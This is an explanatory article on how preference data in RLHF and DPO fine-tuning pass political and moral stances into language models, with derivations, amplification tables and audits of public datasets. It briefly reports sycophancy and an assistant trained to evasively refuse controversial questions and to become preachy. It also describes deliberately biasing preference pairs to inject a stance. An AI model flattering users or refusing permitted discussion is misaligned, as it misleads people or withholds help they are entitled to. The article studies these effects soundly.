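# How preference data passes values and ideology into fine-tuned language models

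## What is preference data, and how does a model learn from it?

Preference data are records of choices between answers. Each record, called a preference pair, holds a prompt and two answers, one that a judge marked as better (the chosen answer) and one marked as worse (the rejected answer). The judge may be a person or another model. Developers of large language models collect many of these pairs and use them for fine-tuning, which means further training of a model that can already write. The aim is to make answers like the chosen ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.

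Developers mostly want this training to make a model helpful and harmless. But people also ask models about abortion, immigration and rent, where choosing between two answers often means choosing between two positions. A label of "better" doesn't show whether an answer was chosen for its quality or its position. Preference data can therefore carry political and moral views into a model, whether or not anyone intends it.

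### Where the pairs enter training

Training starts with a base model. Developers make one by adjusting a network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) well in a very large body of text. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to imitate them. Preference training usually follows. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as three phases, starting with SFT. In the second, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, human labellers pick the one they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a separate reward model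 that can score any answer. In the third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers collect comparisons partly because they are often easier to get than expert answers. Rafailov and colleagues also point out that a model's knowledge is wider than the behaviour anyone wants from it, so training has to select which behaviour the model produces. For example, a model should recognise a misconception that half the population holds, but it should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject. Developers can check this selection against a standard outside the data when a question is factual, but when the question is whether a city should cap rents, the judge's choice is itself the standard.

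Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects remain across conversations without any instruction in the prompt. A system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator places before the user's words (such as "You are a tutor for twelve-year-olds"), shapes answers only while it is present.

In an invented preference pair, the prompt is "Should our city cap rent increases?" The chosen answer is "Yes. A cap lets tenants stay put while the city builds. Exempt new buildings, so that construction stays profitable, and review the limit each year against inflation." The rejected answer is "No, rent caps are bad. They never work and landlords lose money, so basically it's bad for everyone." The chosen answer is better by almost any standard because it makes a concrete proposal and addresses an obvious difficulty, but it also supports the cap, while the rejected answer opposes it. The label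 does not record which of these differences led the judge to prefer the chosen answer. One such pair matters little, because the judge could as easily have seen a careful "no" and a careless "yes," but a problem arises if the chosen answers lean one way across thousands of pairs.

### Values, stance and value injection

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's values as the positions that underlie its answers to value-laden prompts, which call for a normative judgement and not just facts. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for such a judgement, whereas a question about the current immigration rate only calls for facts. Because the underlying positions can't be observed directly, the paper measures the stance each answer takes (support, neutral or oppose). A model's value on a topic is then three numbers, the average probability of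 each stance over many prompts on the topic and several sampled answers to each. A model with 0.6 for support, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose on immigration has, in this sense, a pro-immigration value.

The measure is crude, as Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge. It counts opposition to an immigration policy the same whether the grounds are economic or cultural. The word "values" describes a pattern in the model's output and doesn't imply that the model believes anything. "Ideology" is broader and means a set of stances that occur together across topics, such as support for rent caps, higher taxes on wealth and a larger public sector.

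Value injection is a lasting shift in a model's stances caused by its fine-tuning data. It can be deliberate, as when someone writes, selects or labels pairs so that the chosen answers favour a position. It can also happen unintentionally, when people mean only to reward good answers but the chosen ones lean one way because of who judged them, which model wrote them or how they were filtered. The training procedure and the arithmetic below are the same in either case.

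Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse whatever the user seems to believe, is a well-studied example of the unintended kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it to judges who tend to favour answers that agree with the prompt. A sycophantic model can lean left with one user and right with the next, so its average on a topic may show nothing unusual. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) rests on the more general premise that a reward model can absorb annotators' bias and later training can amplify it.

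### From choices to rewards

To train on choices, one needs a rule that connects them to numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how good the answer is, and that the probability of a judge's preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

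$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, so a reward difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change this probability. The model also assigns the same probability whether one hesitant judge picks an answer six times in ten or ten judges with firm views split six to four.

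Fitting a reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. To do this, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\log$ is the natural logarithm here and below.

The language model then has to score well on this reward without moving too far from where it started:

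$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the model after SFT. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the answers that $\pi$ writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that $\pi$ writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

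Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show how a model trained without the penalty loses that variety. If 51% of labellers prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, the first gets a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximises reward alone will give that answer every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) extends this result to any number of answers. The model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, so its output no longer reflects the minority's preference.

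### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert derives DPO line by line, in a four-step argument, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF and post-training.

Start with the objective above and write the KL term as an average of log ratios. Changing the sign and dividing by $\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of

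$$\log \frac{\pi}{g}, \qquad \text{with} \quad g = \pi_{\text{ref}} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

This would itself be a KL divergence if the denominator $g$ were a probability distribution. It becomes one after division by its own sum over all possible answers, $Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

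The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

The second step is to turn this formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The third step is to put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. This makes the method practical, because computing $Z(x)$ would require an infeasible sum over every possible answer.

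Finally, replace the ideal model $\pi^*$ with the model actually in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and look for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the log ratio of the chosen answer, or the change in its log-probability since training began, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The quantity inside $\sigma$, called the margin, compares these two changes. The average now runs over the pairs in the dataset.

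Three other methods recur in the literature on values. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in the older pipeline. The model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The source of the score varies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the judge that had labelled the preference data scored each new answer by comparing it with one from the dataset. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) resembles DPO but drops the reference model. It trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a set margin. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, one reason to drop the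 reference model is that DPO's implied reward is unreliable for answers to which that model assigns very low probability.

Developers still use DPO, though less often for frontier models than its simplicity would suggest. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a mixture that includes it, but judges that DPO can produce a solid model, not the best one.

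### One pair, worked through

For the two answers about rent, the model is identical to its reference at the start of training, so both log ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 = 0.693$.

Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 8 nats (units on the natural-log scale) and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 12. A gain of 8 nats is enormous for a whole answer, but in an answer of 200 tokens it makes each token only about 4% more probable on average. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the margin is now $0.1 \times (8 - (-12)) = 2$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(2) = 0.127$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the implied rewards now give the judge's actual choice a probability of 88%, up from 50% before training.

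Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight started at 0.5 and has dropped to 0.12. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly therefore change its parameters the most, and a pair's effect shrinks as the model learns it.

The loss depends only on the gap. If the chosen answer had lost 5 nats and the rejected answer had lost 25, the margin would again be 2 and the loss again 0.127. In practice, the preferred answer can become less probable while the loss steadily falls, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO and found that the likelihoods of chosen and rejected answers both fell steeply, on training and test data. The lost probability moves to other answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*'s tests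 on single prompts with one-token answers, when the two answers were close in meaning, the tokens that gained most were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. So DPO will usually make a stance that is common among the chosen answers more probable, but the loss does not guarantee it.

### What the two answers share cancels

The subtraction inside the loss matters a good deal for values because what the two answers share tends to cancel. If both answers open with the same sentence, that sentence adds the same log ratio to each side and cancels exactly from the margin. Shared properties cancel only approximately. When both answers are courteous, a general shift towards courtesy raises both probabilities and leaves the margin about the same. When both support the rent cap, the model learns almost nothing about rent caps from the pair.

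The model learns from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. When a property appears more often in the chosen answers, a single adjustment in favor of that property can widen the margin between chosen and rejected answers in thousands of pairs at once. The property might be accuracy, but it might equally be length, bullet points or a political stance, and the formula doesn't distinguish the intended lesson from the others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several unwanted tendencies of reward models to such imbalances in their training pairs, and cites earlier findings that labels in preference datasets correlate with answer length.

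SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of everything in the example answer, since there is no second answer to subtract. A thousand examples that all support rent caps will teach a model to support them, while a thousand preference pairs in which both answers support rent caps will have little effect on its stance. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference between the stances of the chosen and rejected answers the value gap, and they attribute the small effect of some popular preference datasets on stance to a small value gap. Shapira and colleagues make the corresponding point about reward models, that only mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not, can create a difference in reward between the two.

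A dataset can therefore contain a lot of political text and have little effect on a model's politics. The effect can be large even with little political text if one answer in each of many pairs leans slightly and the judges slightly favour that lean.

### How a small imbalance grows

Suppose that judges see many pairs in which the two answers are equally good, one taking side A of a dispute and the other side B, and that they pick A 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ in favour of A. Now put that difference into the formula for the ideal model. In the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, $Z(x)$ cancels once more:

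$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{0.405/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When judges split 60 to 40 for side A, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. A model that started out taking side A half the time therefore ends with odds of about 58 to 1, which means it takes side A 98% of the time.

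The same formula gives the share of A answers for other splits, always from a starting point of 50%:

| Judges pick A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99% |

Only the column for $\beta = 1$ reproduces the judges' own division. Xiao and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and add that the reference model must also be evenly balanced. If the reference model took side A in 10% of answers, training with a 60% preference for A among the judges and $\beta = 0.1$ would raise that share to about 86%; from 1% it would reach 37%. A model that never took side A would stay at zero. The final stance thus depends on the judges' tilt, the value of $\beta$ and the model's initial leaning. The growth comes from the objective rather than from a fault in any one algorithm. GX-Chen, Prakash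 and colleagues (2026) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a method that optimises the objective correctly will produce this growth, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

The example assumes the same 60% tilt in every pair. Where the tilt varies, a dataset auditor who looks only at the overall share of wins can misjudge which way the data would push the model. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges, the average reward difference follows the average log-odds of the judges' choices, in which a few lopsided defeats weigh heavily. If A wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the comparisons and 1% of the time in the rest, it wins 54% overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09. The reward therefore favours B on average, and light training would push the model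 towards B.

Real training usually does not reach this optimum. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and they acknowledge that deployed systems have neither. Developers also stop training early, which Xiao and colleagues regard as only a partial remedy because the target remains skewed. Finite data can also make training overshoot the optimum. A pair labelled once by one judge looks the same as a unanimous verdict, and the DPO loss on it keeps falling however wide the margin between the two responses becomes. Lambert describes a variant, identity preference optimisation, that softens the target to reduce this overfitting. The 98% is best read as the point towards which training pulls, and measured shifts are often smaller. When Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to push a model towards a stance it had seldom taken after SFT, the model moved only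 part of the way.

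## Who decides what counts as the better answer?

A preference pair depends on several decisions besides its label. Before a judge compares two answers, someone chooses the prompt, picks the models that respond to it and writes the criteria. Afterwards someone filters the pairs, and other developers may reuse them for years. Any of these decisions can widen or narrow the value gap, though the people making them often aren't thinking about contested questions.

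Four older pipelines are well documented and still influence newer ones. Anthropic built HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") from the choices of paid online workers, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) used a language model to judge harmlessness instead. In *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023), 17 models wrote answers and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored them. *Tulu 3* (2024) presents an open training recipe that adapts UltraFeedback's design, with GPT-4o as the judge.

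Newer models have long overtaken the judges in these pipelines, but the data are still used. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five open preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 data, and selected pairs from all five to make a new one, UltraMix.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the answers | Who chose between them | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
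| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | Anthropic's own models | US crowdworkers | Largely the workers' own idea of "helpful" and "harmful" |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | 135,296 helpfulness and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons | Anthropic's own models | People for helpfulness, a language model for harmlessness | 16 written principles for harmlessness |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 340,025 pairs from 63,967 prompts | 17 models, GPT-4 among them | GPT-4 | Scores from 1 to 5 on four aspects |
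| Tulu 3 (2024) | 354,192 pairs in all; 271,409 for the smaller model, 334,302 for the larger | A pool of open and proprietary models, plus the model in training | Mostly GPT-4o | The same four aspects |
| UltraMix (2025) | About 190,000 pairs | The writers behind five earlier datasets | The earlier judges, with a reward model as a check | Prompt quality, reward and type of task |

### The prompts

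A model can learn a stance on rent caps directly from preference data only if some of the prompts are about rent. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic let crowdworkers choose the topics. They held open-ended conversations with a model and wrote every human message. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or help with writing. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery. For Constitutional AI, the researchers used 42,496 such provocations written by people and another 140,335 written by a language model, so a model wrote more than three-quarters of the harmlessness prompts.

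Cui and colleagues drew prompts from six public datasets. They took every training question from two datasets that test for common misconceptions and false premises. They added 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, and 10,000 from each of two instruction datasets. The rest came from a large collection of language tasks. They wanted variety and truthfulness, and did not deliberately add conversations about safety.

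Djuhera and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to sort the prompts in five open datasets by type of task. Information seeking made up about half of UltraFeedback and of HelpSteer2, a small dataset scored by hand. It made up 37–38% of the Tulu 3 data and of ORPO, a mixture of 44,218 pairs from other open sources. Mathematics came second overall, at 29% of ORPO and 17% of the Tulu 3 data. The fifth dataset contains only code. The categories describe tasks rather than subjects. A question about the history of rent control and a question about whether to adopt it could both count as information seeking, so anyone auditing the data for values has to examine the prompts within each category.

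### The answers on offer

A judge can only choose between the answers it is shown. In HH-RLHF, both answers came from Anthropic's models, and if both supported a rent cap, a worker who opposed it had no way to record that view. For one batch of 52,000 helpfulness comparisons, the researchers used a reward model to rank candidate answers, usually 16, and choose which ones to show workers. They had trained that reward model on workers' choices from the first batch, so early workers' preferences helped determine what later workers saw.

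Cui and colleagues tried to prevent any one style from becoming a sign of quality. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that a family's style would appear in both good and poor answers. They also gave each model a system prompt with a principle to follow. One principle for helpfulness was to provide content that was "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful". The researchers wrote one principle by hand for each aspect and had GPT-4 write ten more. GPT-4 therefore wrote some of the answers and most of the principles, and then scored all the answers.

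The Tulu 3 developers also drew four models per prompt, from an updated pool. For some prompts, they made sure that one of the answers came from the model they were about to train. This improved the model's benchmark scores, but meant that the judge's ratings sometimes rewarded or penalized that model's own habits.

### The criteria

In describing HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let workers interpret the words. But they included some values in their instructions by asking workers to reward honesty, politeness and suitable humility, and to expect a polite refusal when a request was highly inappropriate. Workers were to pick the more helpful answer in one task and the more harmful one in the other, and the researchers reversed the harmfulness choices for training.

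A small omission in such instructions can matter. In the harmlessness data, workers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, the researchers told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over an evasive one. In these tests, the model trained to be both helpful and harmless beat the model trained only to be helpful on harmlessness by much less than in the earlier paper. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the new instruction, though they had also changed the company that supplied the workers. Whether silence on a sensitive subject is better than a careful reply is a question of values, which the researchers largely settled with a line in the task description.

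Constitutional AI puts written principles at the centre of its method. For each comparison, the researchers picked one of 16 principles at random and gave it to the judge model as a multiple-choice question. One asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label was the probability that the model gave to each option, so less certain judgements counted for less. When training went on too long, the assistant became preachy and told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers then reworded some principles to discourage accusatory replies, without having to collect new human labels. They said that they had chosen the principles ad hoc for research, and that a wider group of people should redo them. The principles also leave the judge model to work out what a wise person would say about, for example, immigration.

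UltraFeedback scores answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 received a written description of each score from 1 to 5, saw all four answers to a prompt at once, and had to give a reason for each score. The average across the four aspects then determines which answer in a pair is preferred. *Tulu 3* uses the same method with GPT-4o, taking the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and a random lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. Averaging is a value decision too, because it gives an extra point for helpfulness the same weight as an extra point for truthfulness. None of the four aspects concerns balance on contested questions, so a judge model that rates arguments for rent caps as more convincing could score them higher for helpfulness while still following its scoring instructions.

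### From human judges to models

When Anthropic's researchers reviewed the workers who labelled HH-RLHF, about 20 people accounted for roughly 80% of the data. The researchers kept workers who wrote well and held interesting conversations, expecting them to judge well too, and did not select them by how they labelled. When Bai and colleagues later compared labels on about 320 examples, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

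Developers replaced human annotators with models mainly to save money and time. Cui and colleagues argue that money, time and annotators' knowledge limit human feedback, while a model's feedback is cheap to expand and improves as models do. Model feedback appealed to Anthropic partly because changing the objective no longer required a new round of labelling. The *Constitutional AI* researchers also thought a short list of principles was easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. They acknowledged that automation may hide how decisions are made.

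To test GPT-4 as a judge, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. Against the majority vote of the three, GPT-4's agreement rose to 68.6%. GPT-4 therefore matched a student's judgments about as well as another student did. But when a single model labels a whole dataset, any leaning it has recurs across many pairs, and training amplifies it. With many human judges, opposite leanings can at least partly offset each other.

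Benchmark results gave developers another reason to switch. The Tulu 3 team took the prompts from existing datasets, including the human-scored HelpSteer2, and produced new answers and labels with their own pipeline. Models trained on the new versions did better than those trained on the originals. The team also had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B came within 0.1 of GPT-4o. *Tulu 3* gives ease of use, cost and speed as the reasons for choosing GPT-4o. The twelve benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction-following and safety, but none measures political stance, so labels from two judges could produce models with similar scores and different politics.

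### Do model judges favour their own kind?

If a judge prefers answers that resemble its own, its model family's habits gain an advantage in every dataset the judge labels. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 as the judge, and the GPT models had the best average scores on all four aspects. That could reflect this bias, but larger and more capable models generally scored higher throughout the pool, so a fair judge might have produced the same ranking.

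In one published example, GPT-4 judged answers to a question about when to take vitamin D supplements and scored its own below two others. It gave its own short answer 4 out of 5 for instruction-following because the answer could have been more detailed. Two longer answers, from Llama 2 70B and the much smaller UltraLM-13B, got 5. A single example proves little, but it suggests that a judge's preference for detail may sometimes outweigh any preference for its own writing.

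A better test is to compare a judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers. Cui and colleagues did this for 266 pairs in which their own model, trained on feedback that included GPT-4's labels, competed with older OpenAI models. On average, GPT-4 preferred their model in 67.3% of comparisons, people in 64.3%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 76.1%. If GPT-4 were biased toward a model trained on its own labels, one would not expect a rival company's model to choose that model more often than GPT-4 did. The averages also hide large disagreements between GPT-4 and people. On one set of prompts, GPT-4 preferred the trained model in 61.0% of comparisons and people in 46.3%, while on another the figures were 57.1% for GPT-4 and 68.1% for people. A bias toward OpenAI's style could have helped either side, since the opponents were OpenAI models too.

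Citing work from 2025, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, list similarity between judge and writer with length and formatting among the superficial factors known to sway model judges. That is reason to take self-preference seriously, but it doesn't show how often it occurs. The UltraFeedback figures concern judges from 2023 and 2024, and they can't separate self-preference from real differences in quality. Measuring self-preference in a current judge would require answers of matched quality from its own model family and from others, with people judging the same pairs.

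### Labels without a judge

Some newer pipelines don't use a judge. In delta learning, developers pair answers from a larger and a smaller model, usually from the same family, and always count the larger model's answer as chosen. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, describes this kind of preference tuning for its reasoning models. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 developers found that these pairs and judge-labelled pairs complement each other.

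With no judge, the decision passes to whoever picks the two models. Any habit that the larger model has more often than the smaller one becomes a sign of the better answer. Curci and colleagues work out how strong a sign. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers that have some property, and $p_r$ the share for the smaller model. Someone who sees only that property, and guesses when the two answers don't differ in it, will identify the chosen answer with probability

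$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

Their examples are matters of style, but the formula applies equally to a stance. If the larger model supports rent caps in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 40%, support for rent caps identifies the chosen answer 65% of the time. More data from the same two models will not weaken this pattern. The larger model might also lean left on housing and right on immigration, and a student can learn both leanings even if they balance out in the total.

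Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made for the small open model OLMo 2 1B, in which many models had written the answers and a model judge had ranked them. They replaced the answers with those of a single pair of models, such as Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, and ranked them by model size. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions, averaged over several pairs, lowered it by 0.14. Using answers from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models they tested. The experiments measured capability and style, so any effect on stance is an inference from the formula. Curci and colleagues also point out, in discussing length, that mixing in more models will not remove a habit that stronger models generally share. The same would apply to a shared political leaning.

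Preference pairs can also be made without a judge by writing one answer to be better and the other to be worse. Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* to teach a model the values in a document. They used IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A single teacher model, Mixtral 8x7B, identified the passages that contained values, then generated a question about each, an answer faithful to the passage and an answer that contradicted it. The faithful answer was treated as the preferred one. This produced about 164,000 examples from the guidelines and 76,000 from the declaration, with no human labelling. The researchers openly chose whose values to teach when they picked the documents, but Mixtral's output determined what those values implied in each case.

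### Filtering and mixing

Anthropic's workers could mark how strongly they preferred an answer. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. On a contested question, where a fair-minded worker might find it hard to choose, this removes some of the hesitant judgments and counts the remaining mild preferences the same as strong ones.

The Tulu 3 developers used benchmark scores to choose the data for the final preference mixture. They tried three specially written sets of pairs and kept the one for instruction-following, at least for the smaller model, because it raised the average score. They left out the sets for mathematics and code, which had lowered it slightly. Developers who selected pairs about politics in a similar way would keep or reject them according to their effect on tests of other skills.

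Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels by having a separate reward model score both answers in every pair. In four of the five datasets, its scores matched the labels only 70–80% of the time. The exception was the code dataset, where one answer in each pair contains a deliberate bug. Some of the mismatches arose because GPT-4 sometimes gave two UltraFeedback answers the same score, which made the choice between them arbitrary.

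To build UltraMix, the researchers largely discarded pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model's scores, favoured well-written prompts, and then added more mathematics, code and information seeking. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tulu 3 data, but models trained on it scored higher on average over 14 benchmarks, with 56.0 against 54.0 for a Llama model and 62.1 against 59.6 for a Qwen model. However, the reward model was itself trained on a mixture of earlier preference datasets. Where it shares a leaning with the original judge, the filter will preserve that leaning and may remove some of the pairs whose labels go against it.

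### One dataset's descendants

UltraFeedback shows how judgments about which answer is better can pass from a dataset into a reward model and then into a chat model. Cui and colleagues, who created the dataset, were the first to reuse it. They trained a reward model, UltraRM, on 749,702 comparisons, of which 340,025 (45%) came from UltraFeedback. Another 118,263 came from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so UltraRM was trained on the choices of a few dozen crowdworkers as well as those of GPT-4. They then used UltraRM to train a chat model by reinforcement learning.

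The Tulu 3 developers took prompts from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, generated new answers and had GPT-4o label them. They kept UltraFeedback's four aspects and its practice of averaging the scores, but not GPT-4's verdicts on the old answers. Their final mixtures include 41,635 pairs made this way.

UltraMix draws on both UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 data, which overlap so substantially that Djuhera and colleagues had to remove duplicates. They trained eight models on the mixture, including versions of Llama, Qwen, OLMo 2 and the Swiss model Apertus. GPT-4's original labels could enter the mixture wherever the new reward model agreed with them. A developer who uses UltraMix today may therefore be training on a choice that GPT-4 made in 2023 between answers from models that hardly anyone still runs. Tracing that choice back is difficult because the Tulu 3 data combine several earlier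 sources without recording the details for each pair.

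## What values do existing preference datasets carry?

Few preference datasets record who made each choice or why, so researchers try to infer the values by classifying the text, testing reward models trained on it, or studying the people who supplied the labels. Most of the text examined so far is about getting information, and very little is about rights or justice. Yet several reward models trained on such data score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, and researchers have not established why.

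### What the text is about

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, classified three fine-tuning datasets by the human values they express. They searched journals in philosophy, ethics and science studies for papers on "human value" and grouped the values they found into seven categories. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF by hand. On a trial set of 200 items that all five had labelled, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

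They used 80% of these labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, and kept the rest for testing. The table gives each category's share of the hand-labelled items and the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many of a category's items it finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category (1 is perfect).

| Category | Share of hand-labelled items | Classifier's F1 |
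|---|---|---|
| Information seeking (for immediate use) | 36.96% | 0.831 |
| Wisdom and knowledge (for understanding) | 30.75% | 0.815 |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | 0.813 |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | 0.808 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | 0.629 |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | 0.649 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | 0.883 |

When people checked 500 of the classifier's decisions, 84% were correct. Obi and colleagues then ran it on all of HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and an Alpaca dataset of instructions answered by GPT-4. Wisdom and knowledge made up 78.17% of WebGPT, 66.56% of Alpaca and about 34% of HH-RLHF. Information seeking came second in Alpaca (26.45%) and HH-RLHF (about 32%), but made up only 5.67% of WebGPT. Justice and rights came last in all three datasets, making up 1.76% of HH-RLHF, 0.17% of Alpaca and 0.04% of WebGPT, or about eight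 of WebGPT's 19,578 answers.

Obi and colleagues worry that a model trained on so few examples of civic and prosocial values will handle them badly, especially in medicine or law enforcement. That concern about coverage is reasonable, but which way the data push a model depends on the value gap between chosen and rejected answers. In HH-RLHF the two sides are almost identical: 33.84% against 33.71% for wisdom and knowledge, 31.71% against 31.82% for information seeking, and 1.76% on both sides for justice and rights. This fits what Bhatia and colleagues found in other standard datasets. Obi and colleagues could not make the same comparison for WebGPT or Alpaca, because their audit covered only one of the two answers in each WebGPT comparison and a single answer per instruction in Alpaca.

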